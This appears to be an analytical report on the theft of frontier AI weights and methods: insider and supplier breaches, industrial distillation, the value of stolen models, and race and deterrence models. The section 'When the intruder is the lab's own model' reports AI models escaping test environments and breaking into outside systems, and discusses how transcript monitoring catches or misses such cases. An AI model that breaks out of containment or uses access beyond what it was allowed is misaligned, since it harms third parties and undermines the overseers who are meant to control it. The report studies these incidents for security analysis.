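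OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), they decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The public learned of the breach from the press about fifteen months later.

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is much better documented because it went to trial. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied confidential files from Google's network to his personal account. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors put the number at more than 500 at trial, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* cites a 2025 indictment that alleged more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into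 a supercomputer for training models. During the same period a young Chinese technology company offered Ding a senior post, and in 2023 he founded another. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his company, an intern used Ding's badge to make it seem that he was at the office.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it.

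Ding's theft convictions stood, and he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution. The judge exceeded the standard range of zero to six months because he thought it understated how serious the theft was. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

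The judge found too little evidence that the Ding case was an example of Chinese state espionage, although people often cite it as one. The case shows how much one employee with ordinary access can copy in a year.

Several incidents in 2026 began at suppliers. In April, a few members of a private online forum started using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Arab News, 2026) attributes this account to Bloomberg, which cited documents and a person familiar with the matter. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group also benefited from information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup involved in training AI models.

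The group gained use of the model, but none of these accounts claims that it had the weights. The group reportedly avoided using the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating, and told PYMNTS (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*) that it had found no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity beyond its suppliers.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the Mercor break-in to the criminal group Lapsus$, which allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including personal information on the people Mercor recruits. Lapsus$ got in because a different group had already compromised an open-source tool that Mercor used. The break-in then helped unauthorized users reach Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Meta paused its contracts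 with Mercor.

Criminals also broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, twice in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) relies mainly on the company's own notices. Investigators blamed the first break-in on a well-known group that steals for money. The group took billing information and "secrets", the digital credentials that let people and programs into a system. Nobody has publicly identified the second intruder, who reached internal data, customers' billing records and datasets. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, adds that in some cases the first group had access to partly built AI models. Of the 2026 incidents, this came closest to a theft of weights, although no report says the models belonged to a leading lab.

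Greig also describes a wider wave of crime in which hackers take over companies' paid access to AI models and resell it. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in one day. Criminals who want money may find this easier than stealing a model's weights, which they would need many expensive chips to use.

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral carried out the most thorough known intrusion into a leading lab's office systems, then reported it. It got into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software and reached Slack messages, meeting transcripts and details of salaries and job offers. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* gives both sides. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the startup had not reached source code or model weights. The company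 also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for outside testers.

Cathedral's AI agents succeeded in less than 12 hours after its human researchers had tried for a few days and failed. RAND defines its classes of attacker by people, months and dollars, so this case suggests that attackers in each class could now do more than the 2024 scores imply. One incident can't show how much more, especially as Cathedral specialises in this work and has an interest in advertising the result.

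The lack of a known weight theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a lab may not notice that someone has copied its weights. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab may also know about an intrusion for a long time without announcing it, as OpenAI did with the 2023 break-in. Still, a group that had stolen a leading model would find it hard to sell or offer widely without someone recognising it. An undiscovered theft is therefore more likely to be the work of a state that wants the model for itself.

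### When the intruder is the lab's own model

RAND's classes assume that people plan and carry out the attack, sometimes with the help of AI. In 2026, labs also had to deal with models that broke into other organisations' computers without being asked to.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the breach extended to 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

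Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The incidents are therefore at least partly containment failures, of the kind Ladish and Heim meant when they described a team that trusts a standard software container. Anthropic's count leaves out an incident that AISI reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

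A model that works inside a lab is like an insider, because it may have permission to read code, run experiments and use the lab's computers. Background checks and the threat of prison are supposed to stop people like Ding, but neither has an obvious equivalent for a model. However, the lab can record everything the model writes and search the records later, which gives it an advantage over an ordinary employer.

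Such a search can still miss cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and found the fourth case only in August, while assembling records for the outside evaluator METR. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. This result depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by other versions of Claude.

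## What would stolen weights or methods be worth?

A thief who has copied a model's weights still has to run it. An intelligence service that wants a few copies for hacking needs a small number of chips and good engineers. A company that wants to compete with the lab needs thousands of chips, and people who can build the next model when this one becomes outdated.

### From a copied file to a working model

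A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Labs keep the size of their closed models secret, so this rough calculation uses the open-weight Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, and the file takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists 288 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's Rubin R200 chip and 144 for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT. Six of the Nvidia chips or eleven of the Huawei ones would hold one copy, and a working system would need a few more for the conversations in progress. The Huawei chips would also be slower, because a chip has to read weights from memory again for each new token and the Ascend reads at about a fifth of the Rubin's speed.

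Each copy can serve many users at once, so a hundred copies, running on at least 1,100 of the Huawei chips, would be a large workforce for a hacking unit but too few for a company with millions of customers. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Renting is also getting harder because the US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on leasing computing power to Chinese companies. A Chinese lab that stole an American model could run it, but in far fewer copies than the owner.

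The thief also needs software that spreads the model across the chips and keeps them all in use. A lab writes this software for its own chips, so a thief with different chips has to rewrite it. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is doing this kind of work for its own models, moving its code from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to Huawei's equivalent. A strong team can do this, but a small criminal group might find it harder than the theft.

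### Why the value falls with time

In February 2022, hackers stole confidential data from Nvidia. When 80,000 Hours asked Nova DasSarma about it a few weeks later, she called the loss unfortunate, because a lot of chip design depends on know-how that only a few Nvidia engineers have. But she doubted that a thief could do much with the files. Other companies could already open an Nvidia A100 chip with acid and study the circuits under a microscope, and almost certainly had. The hard part was finding very talented people who could turn a design into working chips. Nvidia's competitor AMD already had a chip that performed comparably, but AI developers used it less because its software wasn't as good.

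DasSarma said that by the time anyone had built a product from the stolen files, Nvidia would have moved on to a better generation of chips. She thought the files would be of little use without ongoing access to Nvidia's information and "the hottest team of silicon engineers on the planet". Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, found that Nvidia's share price had not moved when the news came out, which suggests that investors agreed.

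Unlike chip designs, weights are a finished product, and a thief with enough chips can use them without a factory. DasSarma's point that execution is harder than ideas therefore applies more to stolen methods than to stolen weights. Her point about the owner moving on applies to both.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a lab's progress can cancel the benefit of a theft. A rival is nine months behind the lab when it steals and deploys the lab's best model. The rival needs a month to get the copy running, and the lab keeps improving during that time, so the gap falls to one month instead of zero. After that, the rival has to make its own progress. If it advances at half the lab's pace, the gap widens by half a month each month and returns to nine months after 16 months. At nine tenths of the lab's pace, the gap takes 80 months to return to nine.

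If the rival moves at a fraction *p* of the lab's pace, the gap after *t* months is 1 + (1 − *p*)*t*, and it takes 8 ÷ (1 − *p*) months to return to nine.

| Rival's pace, as a share of the lab's | Gap one year after the copy starts running | Time until the gap is nine months again |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 7 months | 16 months |
| Three quarters | 4 months | 32 months |
| Nine tenths | 2.2 months | 80 months |
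| The same | 1 month | Never |

The last column shows how long the rival stays closer to the lab than it was before the theft, but the theft can matter for longer than that. After 16 months, a rival moving at half the lab's pace would be nine months behind, compared with 17 if it had stolen nothing. In this version, the rival never loses the eight months it gained.

That assumes the thief can improve the stolen model as well as it could have improved its own. A thief that can only run the copy gains much less, because the copy doesn't improve while everyone else's models do. If the thief's own research keeps pace with the lab's, its own models will match the stolen one after eight months, and the copy will then be worth nothing to it.

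Repeated access is worth more than one theft because each new copy shrinks the gap again. A rival that progresses at half the lab's pace and steals its newest model once a year stays one to seven months behind for as long as the thefts continue. If it steals one every six months, it is never more than four months behind. Distillation works in a similar way, and the companies that do it seem to care a lot about having the latest model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that MiniMax was collecting answers from Claude when a new version came out, and switched to it within 24 hours.

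### If the stolen model speeds up research

The example treats the rival's pace as fixed, but a stolen model that can write software might change it. ChinaTalk points out that AI research is mostly software work, so a model that codes by itself can help build its own successor. Suppose the stolen model raises the rival's pace from half the lab's to nine tenths. The rival would then take 80 months, instead of 16, to fall as far behind the lab as it was before the theft.

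However, the lab has the same model and will soon have a newer one. If AI help doubles the pace of both, the lab makes two months' worth of progress at the old rate each month, and the rival makes one. The gap then grows by a month each month, so it is back to nine months after only eight months. The rival can overtake the lab only if it progresses faster. At one and a quarter times the lab's pace, it would draw level in four months.

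A thief with fewer chips than the lab will probably not progress faster, because experiments need computing power as well as code, and the lab can also run more copies of the model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues more generally that a shared advance changes the race only if it helps developers with little computing power much more than those with a lot. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, researchers at Chinese labs have suggested that models able to build their own successors may rely on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers lack. A thief who took only the weights would lack that infrastructure too.

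The example looks much worse for a lab that pauses to make its systems safe. A rival working at half the lab's earlier pace would need 18 months to catch up from nine months behind, but only two months from one month behind. DasSarma had a related worry in 2022, that nobody knows how much larger a model would have to be before it could rapidly improve itself. She told 80,000 Hours that a developer who thinks the difference in size is small should work harder to guard even models that seem unable to do so.

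### What a stolen method is worth

A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that, in this respect, some insights are worth more than any single model. Their example is training models with human ratings. Someone who stole that technique before its inventors published it could have made all their own later models much more usable.

By one estimate, the computing power needed to get a given result halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs roughly three times as much computing power as the leader to get the same result, and one whose methods are two years out of date needs roughly eight times as much. Stealing the newer methods would let the rival make up that difference with the chips it already has.

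This converts only crudely into months of lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite growth of about fivefold a year in the computing power used to train leading models. Together with the threefold gain from methods, that makes fifteenfold progress a year. On this scale, a rival that stole a year's worth of methods, a threefold gain, might catch up by about five months, compared with eight for the stolen model in the example. But the trend is an average over the eleven years to 2023, and a single insight could be worth far more or almost nothing.

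An insight also loses its value when something better replaces it or when other people discover it for themselves. A thief can't always tell how long that will take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

Labs use most of their research computing power to find out what works. Epoch AI therefore concludes that a competitor who learns what works from the leading labs could replicate their results for a fraction of the original cost. A thief with a complete record of the experiments could in principle skip most of them.

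Someone who stole a lab's methods would still have to train a model, but good methods can greatly reduce the hardware needed. In early 2025, DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek put the cost of one model's final training run at $5.6 million, but according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A thief who lacked such hardware could still sell the methods to someone who had it.

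### Copying abilities without a break-in

Distillation, which needs no break-in, works much like basic training, except that the model (the student) learns to predict the tokens of another model's (the teacher's) answers instead of ordinary text.

A developer chooses a skill, such as repairing software, and prepares a large number of tasks that require it. It sends these to the teacher and saves the replies. It can then throw out bad replies, which is easy for code because a program either passes its tests or fails. Next it trains the student on the tasks and replies, adjusting the student's weights to make it more likely to produce each token of the teacher's reply. As the think tank CNAS (2026) explains, the developer can improve particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

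This saves a lot of computing because the student sees finished solutions. A lab without a better model to learn from has to use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Most early attempts at a hard problem fail. According to Hindustan Times, American companies now spend more than half of their computing on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In an example from the same article, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

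DeepSeek owned both models in that experiment, and many developers similarly distil their own models into smaller ones. American labs object when a competitor distils their models without permission. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the student can learn a dangerous skill without the teacher's safeguards. OpenAI particularly wants to protect the reasoning that its models write out before they answer, because it can contain information that the answer omits.

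On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies said that the companies had collected billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models.

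The agencies' advisory also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for its R1 and V3 models. Several of them, including GPT-5, came out months after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, so they can only have contributed to later versions. The timing is also tight for the claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, about six weeks later at most, so Fable 5's answers could have improved the last stages of training but not much else.

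The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, saying they had no basis in fact or law, and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. None of the six companies replied to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

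In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, it had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, and ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. These counts come from Anthropic, the target of the campaigns, and they don't measure how much the exchanges improved the companies' models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged the effect of the campaigns disclosed in February to be very mixed.

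### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May, it estimated that open-weight models from any country had been an average of four months behind closed ones since the start of the year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

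Kimi K3 briefly made these numbers look out of date. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of web page and app design, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. But in *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put the model at least four months behind and guessed six. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found it well below the newest leading models at hacking.

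People disagree partly because they measure the gap differently. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But a small difference in scores can still take many months to close. Even estimates in months are imprecise, because scores rise in jumps as labs release new models. The pseudonymous scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that a follower's model rarely has exactly the same score as an older one from the leader, so the estimate depends on which model with a similar score the analyst picks, or on a line drawn through all of them.

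By late 2026, most estimates of the gap between the leading models and the best Chinese or open-weight ones were close to half a year. In September, Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months for the best Chinese models, and ChinaTalk gives six to seven. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to grow to as much as nine months because of the new limits on chips and distillation. It cites an index on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 points and the best Chinese model scores 47.

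Most of these figures compare released models, but American labs often wait months to release their best ones. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead. A thief inside a lab could take an unreleased model, which no customer can distil.

### What a theft would add

Chinese developers are about half a year behind, so a theft can advance them by at most about that much. How much they would gain in future depends on why they are so close now. According to ChinaTalk, the think tank IFP estimated that having 16 times as much computing power should give American labs a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about six and a half of those months. The fifteenfold yearly progress calculated above implies a similar lead of a little over 12 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft likewise told Hindustan Times that the gap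 could almost double without distillation.

Beren (2026) disputes this in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He agrees that answers from a leading model give a student model a very good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress or that losing them would slow it much. The estimate of six and a half months rests partly on DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, which are limited evidence for a claim about a whole country's industry.

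Better evidence of how much distillation matters may come now that American labs have started to block it. In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers recovered the model's hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and in 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards. Anthropic says its own measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of its revenue. If Chinese models now fall further behind, that would be evidence that distillation mattered a good deal, but the new limits on renting chips came at about the same time and will make the cause hard to identify. The defences may also fail. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

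If the defences work, they will make the weights more attractive to steal, because rivals will be further behind without them. Suppose a theft brings a rival to within one month of the lab. The rival gains five or six months if it would otherwise be six or seven months behind, and about a year if it would otherwise be 13 months behind. It could also distil the model as much as it liked, because on its own machines it could ask any number of questions, read all of the model's reasoning and record the probability the model gives to every possible token.

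Stolen weights also include abilities that distillation has so far copied badly. A distilled model learns mainly what its developer thought to ask the original model about, whereas the weights contain everything the original can do. Kimi K3's weak results at hacking may be an example, since The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* mentions distillation as a possible explanation. For someone who wants a model for cyberattacks, the gap in hacking ability is the one that matters, and it may be larger than the average gap.

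Neither copying nor theft takes a follower past the leader, since a stolen model is only as good as its owner's was on the day of the theft. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, told his staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models because that would make it difficult ever to surpass the leaders. According to Hindustan Times, he admitted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. But Epoch AI notes that catching up can make it easier to overtake later. A rival with good researchers could use a stolen model to catch up and then try to overtake the leader, so it would have more to gain than a thief who can only run the copy.

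## How would a theft change the competition between states?

Suppose a lab is seven months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend four months testing a new model before building on it. If the rival keeps advancing at the lab's usual pace during the tests, the lab finishes them with a three-month lead. Now suppose the rival has stolen the lab's best model and is only one month behind. The same four months of testing would leave the lab three months behind, so it would have to give up first place to do them.

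How much a theft matters depends on how much a state loses by coming second. At a White House event in September 2026, President Trump said "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A government that believes this will be very reluctant to spend four months on testing.

### A race in which care costs speed

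*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

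A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, which will rarely change the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but often will if they range from 0 to 1.

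Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. The reasoning is easiest to follow when every team knows every other team's capability. Say the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by being less careful, with a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then also its chance of success. If it gives up instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which the runner-up values at (1 − *e*)*s*. Giving up is better as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would cut corners and overtake it. If its lead is at least as large as *e*, the leader chooses complete safety.

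A larger lead lets the leader be more careful. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. At exact parity, the leader takes no precautions and disaster is certain. No real lab would go that far to avoid a tie, so these numbers are useful mainly for showing the direction of the effect.

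### What the racers know about each other

The most surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues compared the public case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which nobody knows even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows itself | Everyone knows everything |
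|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, has an even chance of winning, so cutting corners would mostly add danger to a win it might have had safely. Once teams know their own capability, weak teams cut corners while strong ones are careful, so the race is dangerous mainly when every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, even if both are strong.

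A leak could therefore raise the danger even if it contained no weights and no methods. With full enmity and a range of 3, a leak that revealed both teams' progress to everyone would raise the chance of disaster from 15% to 30%. But when the teams are less hostile and capability matters less (the fourth row of the table), publicity lowers the danger from 56% to 42%, because a runner-up that can see it is far behind stops taking risks. Complete ignorance is the only condition that is never more dangerous than the others, and labs that publish test scores every few weeks can't go back to it.

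None of the columns covers spying, where the thief knows about the lab but the lab does not know about the theft. Suppose the lab with a lead of 0.4, an enmity of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.8 has its lead secretly cut to 0.1. Under the model's rules, the rival can then win with a safety level just under 0.7, so the chance of disaster is about 30%. If the lab discovers the theft and both sides adjust, the chance is 80%. In this extension of the model, most of the added risk comes when the lab finds out and starts to hurry. The comparison assumes that the thief is as good as the lab at turning precautions into actual safety, which may overstate the thief's ability.

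All these figures depend on strong assumptions. The best score always wins, the winner takes everything, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the teams make a single choice. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed the first of these by adding luck. In their version, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores and on a number *m* that they call decisiveness:

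P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × A's lead in score)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718...

A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if decisiveness (*m*) is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50. When the race is less decisive, a state gains less by cutting corners, so both sides become more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the case they plotted. Whether a leak about a lab's progress does harm therefore depends on whether a small lead would decide the race, and nobody knows whether it would for AI.

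In another version of the model, the loser's carelessness also adds to the danger, as it would if both states were testing risky systems. This change makes the race more dangerous regardless of what the two sides know. This version is closer to the situation after a theft, when two states have a powerful system and either could have an accident.

The assumption of a single choice matters just as much. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that share the risk of a disaster and repeatedly decide whether to advance. When that risk is high compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the others do. If firms can't reliably see whether their rivals have stopped, the result is a war of attrition in which each waits for another to give up first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities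 make a slower pace harder to sustain. A spy who can confirm that a rival has paused might make a mutual pause possible, though the same spy's reports could also speed up a race.

### When a smaller gap calms a rival

A theft also changes how the thief feels about its position. A country that had been taking wild risks because it feared being left behind might become more careful once it caught up.

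In theory, a theft could raise or lower the risk, depending partly on how hostile the two states are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when a state uses a new technology before it has learned to control the risks. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so a theft that let it catch up would create a new danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same line of work as showing that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A theft that closed the gap between bitter rivals could therefore reduce the risk.

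There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned them more immediately, but raised the chance that they would suffer a setback if they won or tied. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, and players who were ahead chose it less often. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were also about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just made one.

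If states behaved like these players, a theft would make the thief more careful and the lab less careful, but the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger. It is also weak evidence. Both hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed, and they found these patterns by exploring the data afterwards. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. A player's setback also harmed only that player, whereas the disaster that worries AI researchers would harm everyone.

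During the Cold War, the United States rushed to build missiles because it wrongly thought it was behind the Soviet Union. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force estimated in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had 40. Better information about the Soviet programme would have removed the original reason for the rush, though the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

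*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly named two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that endangers China's critical infrastructure. He didn't say that either model had been used against China. A ministry that sees these models as a threat has a defensive reason to want them as well as an offensive one, because it might feel safer with a copy.

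Sharing discoveries could calm the competition somewhat, as a theft might. *The IAEA Solution* considers a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Whether such a pact can hold depends on how far ahead the leader is. A laggard that can steal the discoveries has less reason to promise anything for them, so a theft may both close the gap and deprive the leader of its best bargaining chip.

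### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. It argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's project if the rival came close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The great power would fear being left behind and would not trust its rival's good intentions. It might begin by quietly spoiling a training run and, if that failed, go as far as attacking data centres.

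"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a stand-off called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate AI has less reason to make one. The paper argues that this threat is credible because AI projects are so easy to damage. They need enormous data centres, which give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground, and chips from a fragile supply chain.

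This strategy gives information security a limited role. Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to keep weights away from rogue actors such as terrorists, who could use them to attack computers or make biological weapons. They consider it implausible that a lab could keep its weights from a superpower, and they include weight theft among the escalating steps states could take against each other. They even see spying as useful, because a government that can see what its rival is building doesn't have to assume the worst.

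In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) advise states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this argument, the possibility of theft gives such a country a way to avoid falling behind without violence.

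Several critics doubt that the threat would work:

- **Where is the line?** Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out. AI progress has no such obvious threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one, a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without people. They add that vague threats can work too. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out.
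- **Could a rival see it crossed?** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to watch each other's progress than the strategy assumes. David Abecassis adds that the decisive stage might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years.
- **Why would the threat make anyone stop?** Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from RAND, observe that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, and might choose less provocative methods.
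- **Is the threat believable?** One of the RAND critics goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and argues that neither the United States nor China could carry out the basic threat without nuclear weapons.

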